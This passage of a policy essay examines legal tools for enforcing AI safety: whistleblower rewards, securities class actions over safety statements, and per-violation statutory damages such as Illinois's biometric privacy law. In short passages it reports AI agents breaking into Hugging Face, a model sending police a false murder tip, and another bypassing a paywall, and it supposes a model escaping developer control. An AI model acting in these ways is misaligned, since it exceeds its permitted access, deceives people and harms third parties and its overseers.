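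Rewards might also encourage people to delay reporting. Scheetz and Wall ran an experiment with office workers and managers on frauds above and below the SEC's $1 million threshold, and knowing about the reward seemed to make them more inclined to wait. In follow-up interviews, many were unsure whether the threshold applied to the size of the fraud or the sanctions. A safety law with a fixed penalty per violation would create a similar temptation, since someone who waited for a second skipped test before reporting would be entitled to a share of two penalties.

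It is hard to tell whether rewards prevent misconduct, because Dodd-Frank covered every listed company at almost the same time. In some states, however, insiders could already collect a reward for reporting accounting fraud at a company if the state's pension fund owned its shares. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) uses these companies as a comparison group, since Dodd-Frank changed much less for them than for other companies. Scores on a standard measure of fraud risk fell by up to 22% at the newly exposed companies, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*.

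Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* reports that an earlier version of the research, by Lee alone, estimated the reduction at about 7%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The risk scores reflect warning signs such as inflated sales or overstated inventory, not proven fraud. This is partly an advantage, because rewards also expose more fraud, so the number of proven cases could rise even while companies were becoming more honest.

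In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd survey the research and call the evidence "rather encouraging". The encouraging evidence mostly concerns financial misconduct, where the fraud has a dollar value and the penalties are large.

### Thirty whistleblowers

AI safety breaches may attract a different type of whistleblower. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied a random sample of 30 people from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and news coverage to record each person's apparent motives, the path the report took and what happened afterward. They give a range where the record was unclear.

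At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to act partly for moral reasons. Money played a part for 27%, and a grudge for at least 33%. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, including four who received death threats, and whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57%. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organization, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside. At least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

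One of the 30 was David Lochridge, who worked for OceanGate, the company that built the *Titan* submersible. In 2018 he warned that the company had not adequately tested the hull. OceanGate fired and sued him, and he dropped his complaint to the federal workplace safety agency as part of a settlement. In 2023 the *Titan* imploded on a dive to the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board. No reward program covered what he knew, and there was no large fine to fund a reward.

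Beri and Baker acknowledge the limits of their sample. It is small, and it contains only people whose reports succeeded and became famous, which probably explains why just 13% sought anonymity. Because it leaves out people who reported without effect and those who stayed quiet, it can't show why some people report or why some reports succeed. Whistleblowers also tend to describe their own motives flatteringly. They tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case, but that correction relies on judgment.

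The 27% figure for money is weak evidence of how well rewards would work, because only four of the 30 used a legal route that could have paid them. A more useful reading is that moral motives get some people to speak despite the sacrifice, and that a reward could reduce the sacrifice for others. Payment could also crowd out the moral motive. Beri and Baker report that experiments on this have had conflicting results, but conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. They recommend paying AI whistleblowers a larger share than the SEC's 10 to 30%, unless the penalties are high enough to make up for the smaller share.

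### The AI researcher's decision

An AI developer's staff can already use the SEC program if the company has deceived investors. For example, if the company told investors that it had tested every model when it had not, an employee with the test logs could send a tip and qualify for a reward. The program covers private companies that sell shares to investors as well as listed ones. It does not cover a developer that breaks its safety framework or fails to report an incident, unless the developer has also misled investors about that failure.

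Employees of AI companies would see evidence of violations that they could report in a tip. According to an article in ProMarket, disclosure failures and poor record-keeping leave a paper trail that employees can see, whereas market manipulation is largely invisible from inside one company. Skipped tests, missing reports and overruled safety reviews would leave a similar trail.

The SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and penalties in AI cases may be too small to qualify. In the SEC's first cases over false claims about AI, in March 2024, the investment firms Delphia and Global Predictions paid $225,000 and $175,000. Neither amount would have qualified for an award. If California copied the SEC program for its AI law, SB 53, the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation would not qualify either. If the state dropped the threshold, the reward from that maximum penalty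 would be $100,000 to $300,000.

Dey and colleagues studied False Claims Act whistleblowers, who could expect an average reward of about $140,000 and lost about $6,500 a year in income over the long term. The reward therefore covered more than 20 years of lower income. The study inferred income from each person's neighborhood, so it probably missed some losses. Even so, reporting makes financial sense for a hospital billing clerk.

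The incentive doesn't work for a researcher at a frontier developer. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Such stock normally vests in stages, and employees who leave lose the unvested part. Pay at the top is far higher. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was talking about a competitor, so the figure deserves some caution. A 30% reward would match it only if the penalty exceeded $333 million.

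The table assumes that a researcher who speaks up loses $3 million in unvested stock, or two years' worth at the OpenAI average. None of these laws pays a reward now. The last column gives the chance of success at which the expected value of a 30% reward would equal the loss.

| Penalty | Reward at 10 to 30% | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, one violation) | $100,000 to $300,000 | Impossible |
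| $3 million (RAISE Act, repeat violation) | $300,000 to $900,000 | Impossible |
| $30 million (RAISE Act as first passed, repeat violation) | $3 million to $9 million | 33% |
| $600 million (EU maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue) | $60 million to $180 million | 1.7% |

Raising the percentage would not make reporting profitable in the first two rows. Even a researcher who received the entire penalty would not recover the $3 million under SB 53, and would break even under the RAISE Act only if success were certain.

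Anonymity matters more. If the company had only a one-in-ten chance of identifying the person, the expected loss would fall from $3 million to $300,000. The RAISE Act's repeat penalty would then justify a tip with a one-in-three chance of success. But anonymity is harder to keep at an AI developer than at a bank with 100,000 employees, because perhaps a dozen people at the developer know that a particular test did not take place. Beri and Baker also describe the industry as tight-knit, which makes gossip more likely and a damaged reputation harder to escape.

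The $3 million may overstate the loss for some people. Researchers with rare skills can find work quickly. Dey and colleagues traced the careers of 89 False Claims Act whistleblowers and found that 52% moved to a job at least as good as the old one. A safety researcher could also move to a university or a nonprofit, at much lower pay. The loss is greatest for someone who has to leave the field. A visa holder who loses the job may also have to leave the country.

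A state could instead pay a fixed sum, such as $3 million, for information that led to a finding of a serious breach, and fund it with a levy on developers. The reward could exceed the penalty, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is unlikely to stage a violation with an employee to profit from a $3 million reward. It is more likely that an employee would skip a test and then report it, so the state would need a rule like the SEC's that reduces awards to people who took part in the violation.

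### OpenAI's confidentiality agreements

Rewards give employees no incentive to report if they have waived their right to collect them. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported on a letter to the SEC's chair from whistleblowers at OpenAI. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to waive their right to whistleblower rewards, get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and accept non-disparagement terms with no exception for reports to the SEC.

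An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to prove that the agreement silenced anyone. In 2023 it fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over such agreements. That year it also fined Monolith Resources, an energy company, $225,000 for requiring departing employees to waive their right to a reward. Monolith was privately held, so OpenAI's private ownership would not have been a defense.

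OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC does not appear to have penalized OpenAI over the agreements.

A 10 to 30% share of a fine like D. E. Shaw's would be $1 million to $3 million. Under current law, an OpenAI employee could therefore earn more by reporting an unlawful clause in an employment contract than by reporting that the company had released a dangerous model without testing it.

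Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign its exit agreement. He told the New York Times that this put about $1.7 million of equity at risk, most of what he owned. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo was willing to lose the money, which fits Beri and Baker's finding about moral motives, but studies of whistleblowers don't include his colleagues who signed and stayed silent.

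### Protection without payment

Congress's main proposal for AI insiders is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792 and H.R.3460). Senator Charles Grassley, who had championed the 1986 changes to the False Claims Act, introduced the Senate bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would bar employers from punishing employees or contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. The bill would protect reports to supervisors as well as to regulators and Congress.

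Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If it did not decide within 180 days, they could sue in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and other damages. Employers could not use a contract to take away these rights or send the dispute to private arbitration. The bill would cover more people than SB 53, which protects only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents.

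Neither version appears to have become law. Both expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but the bill already had Republican sponsors, so the main obstacle may be limited legislative time rather than partisan opposition.

The bill contains no reward, and adding one would be hard. A whistleblower's reward is a share of a penalty, and the federal government has no general AI safety law that imposes penalties. Failing to respond to a danger may not break any federal law. The bill could protect a researcher who reports the danger, but if no law was broken, the government could not win a case and collect a penalty to fund a reward.

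Protection alone has a weak record. Dyck and colleagues found no effect from the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, although their data covered only about two years after it passed. Protection compensates people only after they have suffered, and only if they can prove that the company punished them for speaking up. It would still make people who had already decided to speak for moral reasons less likely to lose their income during the dispute, a problem that a reward does not address.

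### Tips about smuggled chips

Rewards are easier to arrange for breaches of export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would create a whistleblower program at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces those rules. Whistleblowers would receive 10 to 30% of the fines, as they do at the SEC. The bill does not appear to have become law. Beri and Baker also suggest a whistleblower program for export controls, along with special visas for informants abroad, because many people who know about shipments are outside the United States.

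The penalties are large enough to make such a program attractive to employees, because a civil fine for an export violation can reach twice the value of the transaction. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei without a license. Under the proposed program, an employee whose tip led to that settlement would have earned between $30 million and $90 million.

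Chip smuggling often involves small intermediaries, some of which may exist only for one shipment. If a whistleblower program pays a share of what the government collects, a fine on a company with no assets produces no reward, so the best-paid tips would concern established manufacturers and distributors.

The export rules tie the penalty, and therefore the reward, to the size of the deal. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have similarly tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million, and a reward of 10 to 30% would have been $10 million to $30 million.

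## Securities class actions over safety statements

An insider who tells the SEC that an AI developer deceived its investors gets a reward only if the agency acts. The investors can also sue the developer themselves under existing securities law. A securities class action combines the claims of people who bought a company's shares while a false or misleading statement was inflating the price. If the statement was about safety, the suit enforces something close to SB 53's truthfulness duty, without needing the California attorney general to act.

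### How the suit works

Most of these cases use Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule against fraud in the buying and selling of securities. Investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially misleading statement and that they lost money because of it. Suppose a listed developer tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release. A newspaper then reports that the developer skipped the tests on its latest model, and the share price falls. Law firms watch for such falls, look for earlier statements that the news contradicts, and advertise for investors who bought shares between the statement and the news.

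Investors must also have relied on the statement, though few will have read it. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court let judges presume reliance when shares trade on an efficient market. The price on such a market reflects public information, so anyone who buys at that price relies indirectly on the company's public statements. Without this presumption, each investor would have to prove reliance separately, which would make a class action impractical.

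Congress made these suits harder to bring in 1995, overriding President Clinton's veto. Many members believed that law firms were suing after almost any sharp fall in a share price, and that companies were settling because defending the cases was expensive. Investors must now identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and present facts that strongly suggest the company knew it was. They normally cannot demand the company's internal documents until the judge has refused to dismiss the case. Judges also presume that the investor with the largest loss should lead the case, which favors pension funds over individuals recruited by a law firm.

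Under these rules, investors suing over skipped tests would need evidence before they could get the test logs that would prove their case. They would have to rely on former employees, journalists or a government investigation for that evidence. Incident reports would not help, because SB 53 keeps them confidential.

If the judge doesn't dismiss the case, the two sides usually settle. The company's insurance for its directors and officers often pays much of the settlement, and the investors' lawyers take a percentage of it, which the judge must approve.

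### What investors can claim

Suppose the developer has 5 billion shares trading at $100. When the newspaper's story appears, the price falls to $92. Economists hired for the case estimate that $2 of the fall came from a general drop in technology shares and the other $6 from the false statement. Investors bought 1 billion shares after the statement and still held them when the story appeared, so their claim is $6 billion.

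They would receive far less. According to the 2025 edition of Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements*, the median settlement in cases with estimated losses above $1 billion was 3.0% of those losses. At that rate, the company would settle for $180 million. If lawyers' fees and expenses took about 27%, roughly the overall share in 2025, investors would get about $130 million, or 13 cents for each share on which they lost $6.

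The investors' claim depends on the share price and is not directly connected to harm to the public. The table shows the claim in four versions of the example.

| | Price falls $6 because of the false statement | Price does not move |
|---|---|---|
| The model hurts nobody | $6 billion | Nothing |
| Criminals use the model to do $10 billion of damage to hospitals | $6 billion | Nothing |

The lower right case could happen if investors expected the company to escape liability for the damage. Some might even welcome skipped tests, because skipping them let the company release its model sooner. The hospitals get nothing from a securities suit in any of the four cases and would have to bring their own suits.

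Still, the $180 million settlement is 180 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. A false statement that moves a very large company's share price is therefore worth far more to private plaintiffs than to the state of California.

### Filings, dismissals and fees

Plaintiffs filed 121 securities class actions in the first half of 2026, up from 93 in the previous six months, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). CRA's *Securities Flash* (2026) reports that 47% of the cases filed over the past ten years have been dismissed, 28% have settled and 25% are still open, so dismissals make up 62% of the finished cases. NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) gives the same proportion for the first half of 2026, with 65 dismissals and 40 settlements.

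The median settlement in those six months was $20.0 million, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements* (2026). An institution such as a pension fund led or helped lead 61% of the settled cases with Rule 10b-5 claims. *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation*, by Flores, Starykh and Velikova, reports that fees and expenses for plaintiffs' lawyers made up $797 million of the $2.9 billion in settlements in 2025.

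These figures fit the filing condition from the first section. With a 38% chance of a settlement, a median settlement of $20 million and a 27% share, a law firm can expect about $2.1 million per case. Filing is profitable if the average case costs the firm less than that, and the cases that judges dismiss early cost the least. Fees from successful cases cover the losses on failed ones. Fee-shifting did not let the environmental lawyers in *Dague* cover their losses this way.

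Securities class actions rarely go to trial. Three reached a jury verdict in the first half of 2026, making 2026 the first year since 2009 with more than one verdict. One jury found Elon Musk liable for misleading statements about the number of fake accounts on Twitter. The other two cleared the defendants, including Exxon.

The recent increase in filings came while the SEC was bringing fewer cases. According to Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge* (2026), private lawyers are taking the agency's place, using software to scan for price falls and AI to read company disclosures. Under the Clean Water Act, by contrast, interest groups sued less when the EPA did little enforcing. One likely reason for the difference is that a securities lawyer can earn tens of millions of dollars from a case without government help.

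Cornerstone classifies 15 of the new cases as AI-related, compared with 16 in all of 2025. The 15 cases accounted for 13% of the main category of filings but 73% of the market value that companies lost when the alleged truth came out. Seven involved the development of AI products, and most of the others involved data centers or hardware. According to Law360, the suits typically target statements about what a company's AI can do, when it will be ready and what it will earn. No investors appear to have sued yet over a frontier developer's safety testing. In the nearest equivalent, Tesla's investors alleged that the company had exaggerated the abilities and safety of its driver-assistance software. A federal judge in California dismissed that case in 2024.

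### Suits after accidents

Investors have often sued after accidents and scandals in other industries, with mixed results. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investors alleged that the low injury rates Massey had reported to them were false, and the case settled for $265 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid $350 million to settle a suit over its failure to disclose a security flaw it had found in its Google+ social network.

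The BP case went less well for investors. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, some investors sued over what BP had said about safety before the explosion, and others sued over its estimates of how much oil was leaking afterward. Judges let those suing over the leak estimates proceed as a class, and that group settled for $175 million. Judges refused to certify a class for those suing over the safety statements, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2015. These investors wanted compensation for the fall in share price caused by the disaster itself, but the court objected that some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk.

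An example shows how much this matters. Suppose a disaster would cost a company $50 billion. Investors believe the chance of it is 0.1%, but the company has concealed that it is 1%. The expected cost is $500 million and investors have allowed for $50 million, so the lie has inflated the company's value by $450 million. If the disaster happens, the company's value falls by $50 billion, more than 100 times as much. Investors can fairly say that the lie cost them $450 million, but the rest of the fall was bad luck, and they would have taken that risk anyway at a slightly lower price.

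A similar problem arose in a case against Boeing, where investors alleged that the company had given false assurances about safety before a panel blew off a 737 in flight in January 2024. On July 20, 2026, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision to let them sue as a class, according to Cornerstone. The court found that an expert's list of possible methods was not enough to show how the investors would calculate how much the alleged false assurances had inflated the share price on each day.

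An AI disaster would raise the same difficulty. The price could fall sharply after a catastrophe, but if the developer had concealed a small risk, investors might be able to recover only a small part of the fall. Class actions are better suited to the newspaper example, where the price falls because people learn of the skipped tests before any harm occurs.

### Which safety statements count

Vague statements about safety usually don't make a company liable to investors. After hackers reached the records of hundreds of millions of Marriott's guests, investors sued over the company's statements about the importance of protecting customer data. In 2022 the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claims, because saying that security is important does not describe how good the security is. A suit over an AI company's statement that "we take safety seriously" would probably fail for the same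 reason. But "we completed all the tests in our framework before releasing this model" is a factual claim that test logs could disprove.

Promises about the future are harder to challenge in court than claims about the past. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects plans and forecasts, which make up most of a safety framework, if the company includes meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. A developer that abandoned its framework would still be liable if it later reported having followed it.

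In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to speak. Macquarie owned tanks that stored a heavy fuel oil, and it did not discuss with investors an international shipping rule that was about to destroy much of the demand for that oil. Its shares fell about 41% in 2018 after it disclosed the loss of storage contracts. Half-truths can still violate this part of Rule 10b-5, so a developer that lists the tests its model passed but omits one it failed may be in violation, while a developer that publishes nothing about its tests is not.

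SB 53 makes it harder for AI companies to stay silent about safety, because it requires them to publish documents containing statements that investors can later compare with the facts. The state law gives investors no right to sue, but these statements could be used as evidence in a federal securities suit.

The third type of statement is a warning about something that has already happened. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook told investors that misuse of user data could harm its business. It already knew that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook argued that the warning concerned harm to its business, which had not yet occurred. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let investors proceed with the claim. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024, then dismissed it without deciding the question.

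Courts elsewhere may be less generous to investors. In May 2026 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected a claim that Gap, the clothing company, had misled investors by warning that it might misjudge demand when it already had. According to Cornerstone, the court said the warning concerned "ubiquitous risks in the industry" and not a specific event. An AI model escaping its developer's control is a much more specific event, so warning that it "could" happen when it already had might mislead investors under either court's approach.

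### Which developers investors can sue

The presumption of reliance needs an efficient public market, so it matters a great deal whether a developer is listed.

| Developer | Position in late 2026 | Main obstacle for investors |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet), Meta, Amazon, Microsoft | Listed | AI safety news may barely move the price of such a diverse company |
| SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok | Listed in 2026 | Its bylaws rule out class actions |
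| Anthropic | Launched its share offering in November | Its public warnings about risk are unusually frank |
| OpenAI | Filed confidentially to list in June, with no date chosen | While it is private, each investor must prove reliance |

Rule 10b-5 covers private companies too, but their investors generally have to sue individually. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had no public share price that could fall. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that OpenAI had submitted its confidential IPO filing in June.

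SpaceX has done the most to block these suits. In September 2025 the SEC announced that a clause forcing investors into arbitration would no longer affect whether it let a share offering proceed (Simpson Thacher 2025). SpaceX then became the first major company to use the new policy. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*, the company's bylaws send fraud claims under Rule 10b-5 to arbitration and leave claims about the offering documents to a business court in Texas. Investors must bring their claims individually in either place, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026).

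Shareholders can sometimes sue managers on the company's behalf instead, in a derivative suit. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX allows this only for shareholders who own at least 3% of its shares. In a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $30 billion of shares. State pension officials have objected to the restrictions.

An investor who lost $600 on 100 shares will not pay for an arbitration, so individual claims are worth little. Class actions were meant to solve this problem, but here the defendant's own bylaws bar them. Courts have yet to settle whether such bylaws are valid, and Law360 expects them to become "litigation magnets". Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, amended its corporate law in 2025, and many lawyers think the amendment forbids such bylaws.

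### Anthropic's registration statement

A company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Anthropic launched its offering of 825 million shares on November 10, at an expected price of $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week* (CBS News, 2026) gave November 19 as the planned first day of trading.

People who buy shares in an offering have a stronger claim than Rule 10b-5 gives them. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for a material error in the registration statement even if the error was honest, and buyers generally do not have to prove reliance. The company can also be liable for leaving out something the rules require, so the protection for silence in *Macquarie* does not fully apply. The protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.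 Buyers must trace their shares to the registration statement, which is easiest in the first months, before employees and early investors start selling theirs.

If Anthropic sold the shares at $78 and the price was $60 when investors sued, the claim on all 825 million shares would be almost $15 billion. Anthropic could reduce it by proving that the fall had other causes, such as the autumn's sell-off in technology shares.

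Anthropic has a strong reason to describe its risks fully, because an investor who has read about a possible catastrophe can hardly claim later that the company hid it. The November 10 version of its registration statement warns about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" and says the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover such harm, according to the complaint that four nonprofits filed that week. Few companies have told investors anything similar. The nonprofits quote the warning as an admission of danger, but it also protects Anthropic against claims that it concealed the risk from investors.

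A warning of this kind stops protecting the company once the event it describes has happened. The complaint also cites press reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that one got around a paywall to reach vote data in Georgia. If a registration statement described unauthorized actions by models only as something that might happen, investors could use the argument from the Facebook case. They would still have to show that the omission affected the price. Both incidents were in the news in October, before the offering, so the price probably already reflected them.

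City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports Anthropic's advertising claims about its safeguards alongside public warnings from its staff, one of whom put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A judge would probably treat "strongest safeguards" as sales talk unless it referred to a checkable comparison. The staff warnings also weaken any claim that investors did not know about the danger.

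### Do shareholders just pay themselves?

Critics argue that these suits move money from one group of shareholders to another and pay lawyers for the transfer. In the example, the $180 million settlement costs 3.6 cents for each of the company's 5 billion shares, including those owned by the victims. Investors who bought after the false statement receive 13 cents a share, for a net gain of 9.4 cents, while all other shareholders lose 3.6 cents a share. Shareholders as a whole lose the $50 million that goes to the lawyers. A pension fund that bought shares both before and after the statement largely funds its own compensation.

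Even when insurance covers a settlement, companies still pay for it through their premiums. The executives who made the statement seldom pay anything. CCMR's *Statement Re. Mandatory Individual Arbitration* (2025) argues on cost grounds that replacing class actions with individual arbitration would encourage more companies to list.

The objection is strong if the aim is compensation, but it is weaker for an initial offering because the company itself received the inflated price. Anthropic was selling about 801 million of the 825 million shares in its offering, so a settlement would return part of the buyers' money.

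The main argument for securities class actions is that they deter misconduct. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit interpreted the 1995 Private Securities Litigation Reform Act more strictly than other courts, which made it harder to sue companies in its region. In a 2018 paper, the accounting researcher Justin Hopkins compared those companies with others and found that their misreporting increased. This is good evidence that the threat of a suit affects what companies tell investors. But the study covers financial reporting, where auditors and rules define a false number much more precisely than anyone has defined a false safety claim.

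Private suits also recover more than the government does. Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, reports in *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* that class action settlements totaled $3.7 billion in 2024, compared with $345 million recovered through the SEC. Private suits are less useful for finding misconduct. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees expose far more frauds than law firms do. A class action over AI safety is therefore likely to punish a false statement that an employee or a journalist has already exposed.

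## Fixed sums per violation: Illinois's biometric privacy law and California's PAGA

Investors who sue over a false statement have to show how much it cost them, which proved difficult in the cases against BP and Boeing. A legislature can remove this requirement by setting statutory damages, a fixed sum that a company owes for each violation or each person, whatever the actual loss. Illinois did so in 2008 for companies that collect fingerprints and face scans. California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 (PAGA) lets workers sue for fixed penalties that otherwise only the state could collect. Lawyers have used the two laws to bring thousands of cases, many of them over violations that cost each person little or nothing.

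### From $1,000 to $100 million

Suppose a company breaks a rule in its dealings with 100,000 people, and the law awards each of them $1,000. A class action combining their claims would be worth $100 million, and a 25% fee would be $25 million. A 5% chance of earning that fee is worth $1.25 million to a law firm. If the case costs $400,000 to bring, as in the earlier examples, the firm breaks even with a 1.6% chance of winning.

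Without the fixed sum, the same people might have to prove losses of $20 each. Their claim would be worth $2 million and the fee $500,000, so the firm would need an 80% chance of winning. The fixed sum also makes it easier to get the class approved, because the judge does not have to worry that members lost different amounts.

For the company, a 5% chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $5 million, not counting its own legal bills. A company that is 95% sure it did nothing wrong may therefore sensibly pay $5 million to end the case. The lawyers would receive $1.25 million of that and each class member $37.50.

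### Fingerprints in Illinois

Before a company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires it to tell them in writing why it is collecting the data and how long it will keep it, and to get a signed release. If the company violates these rights, the person can sue and collect $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or their actual loss if that is larger. If they win, the company also pays their legal fees.

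For years almost nobody sued under the Illinois law. *VIDEO*, a summary of trends by two lawyers who defend companies (Maatman and Riley, 2026), puts the average at about two suits a year from 2008 to 2016. The statute already set fixed sums per violation, so money alone was not enough to make people sue. Probably few companies were scanning faces or fingers at first, and it was unclear whether someone who had suffered no harm could win. According to OnLabor's *The Biometric Information Privacy Act*, the law attracted little notice until 2015, when five class actions accused Facebook and the photo company Shutterfly of scanning faces without consent. Workers then began suing employers over fingerprint time clocks.

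In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled unanimously that people can sue under the state's biometric privacy law without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Six Flags had scanned 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach's thumb for a season pass during a school trip, and his mother found out only when he came home. The park argued that the family had no case because the scan had done no damage. The court cited the legislature's reasoning that people can replace a compromised Social Security number but not a thumb, so a law that made them wait for damage before suing would come too late.

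*Who Benefits from BIPA?* (Harger, 2023), a study for a technology industry group, counted 9 suits in 2018, 134 in 2019 and 209 in 2020. The figures in the table, which come from the law firm Duane Morris through Maatman and Riley and Legal Newsline (2026), are much higher, so Harger's counts are probably incomplete. Both sets show the same jump.

| Period | New BIPA suits | What happened |
|---|---|---|
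| 2008–2016 | About 2 a year | First suits against Facebook and Shutterfly (2015) |
| 2017 | Fewer than 60 | Workers sue over time clocks |
| 2019 | More than 300 | *Rosenbach* |
| 2022 | 362 | First jury verdict |
| 2023 | 417 | Court allows a claim for every scan |
| 2024 | 427 | Legislature limits each person to one recovery (August) |
| 2025 | 150 | First full year under the limit |

Most defendants were ordinary employers. Bloomberg Law's *Most Illinois Biometric Privacy Suits Hit Employers, Study Finds* (2023) reports that 88% of the cases in Harger's study concerned staff timekeeping. The largest payment came from Facebook, which agreed to $650 million over its photo-tagging suggestions. Nearly 1.6 million people claimed a share and were due at least $345 each. The lawyers sought up to $110 million in fees, and the judge awarded them $97.5 million.

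The first jury verdict under Illinois's biometric privacy law, in October 2022, was $228 million against the railroad BNSF, according to Capitol News Illinois. That was $5,000 for each of 45,600 truck drivers. The judge later threw out the damages award, and the two sides settled for $75 million.

### Counting scans

The $228 million was based on one violation per driver, but a worker may scan a finger several times a day. Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, scanned hers to access her pay stubs and work computer. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held, four to three, that every scan without consent created a new claim. White Castle estimated that its liability to 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per worker.

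The three dissenters thought that a company obtains a person's fingerprint only once, at the first scan. The majority replied that judges could award less than the maximum and that nothing in the act suggested legislators wanted to bankrupt businesses, and it invited the legislature to clarify the law. White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, less than a thousandth of its own estimate of what it could owe.

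In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same fingerprint by the same method. Under that limit, White Castle would have owed its workers at most $9.5 million if it had been negligent and $47.5 million if it had been reckless. In April 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois applied the limit to pending cases, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The court reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages, not the rules for companies, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

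Filings fell by 65% in 2025, and the total value of settlements fell from more than $206 million to $136.6 million. The amendment probably explains much of the fall, though lawyers interviewed for Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) said other factors contributed. Maatman and Riley describe law firms moving to statutes that allow larger awards. A favorite is California's 1967 wiretapping law, which allows $5,000 per violation and is now used against ordinary website trackers.

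The limit weakens a company's incentive to stop breaking the law. Under the per-scan rule, a company that had broken the law for years still saved money by stopping. With one recovery per person, a company that has already scanned its whole staff illegally owes little more if it continues, unless a judge orders it to stop or finds that it has become reckless.

### Did companies change their conduct?

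The best evidence is a handful of cases. White Castle first asked for consent in 2018, ten years after the law took effect and soon after workers began suing employers. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in November 2021, the year a judge approved its settlement of the Illinois suit, and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. The company cited public concern and unclear regulation, and it was also under a federal privacy order from 2019. The suit was therefore at most one of several causes.

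A large claim for damages may not change a company's conduct, as the cases against Clearview AI show. Clearview collects photographs from public websites and sells a search engine that identifies people by their faces. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit, sued under BIPA and in 2022 obtained a permanent order that bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois law. A separate class action sought damages that Clearview could not pay. The class lawyers instead accepted the value of a 23% stake in the company, and the settlement placed no new limits on its conduct. None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the settlement.

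The Seventh Circuit threw out that settlement in July 2026 (*In re Clearview AI*) because Illinois residents would have received ten shares each and people in most other states one, and nobody had represented the people with one share. The court did not object to a settlement for money alone.

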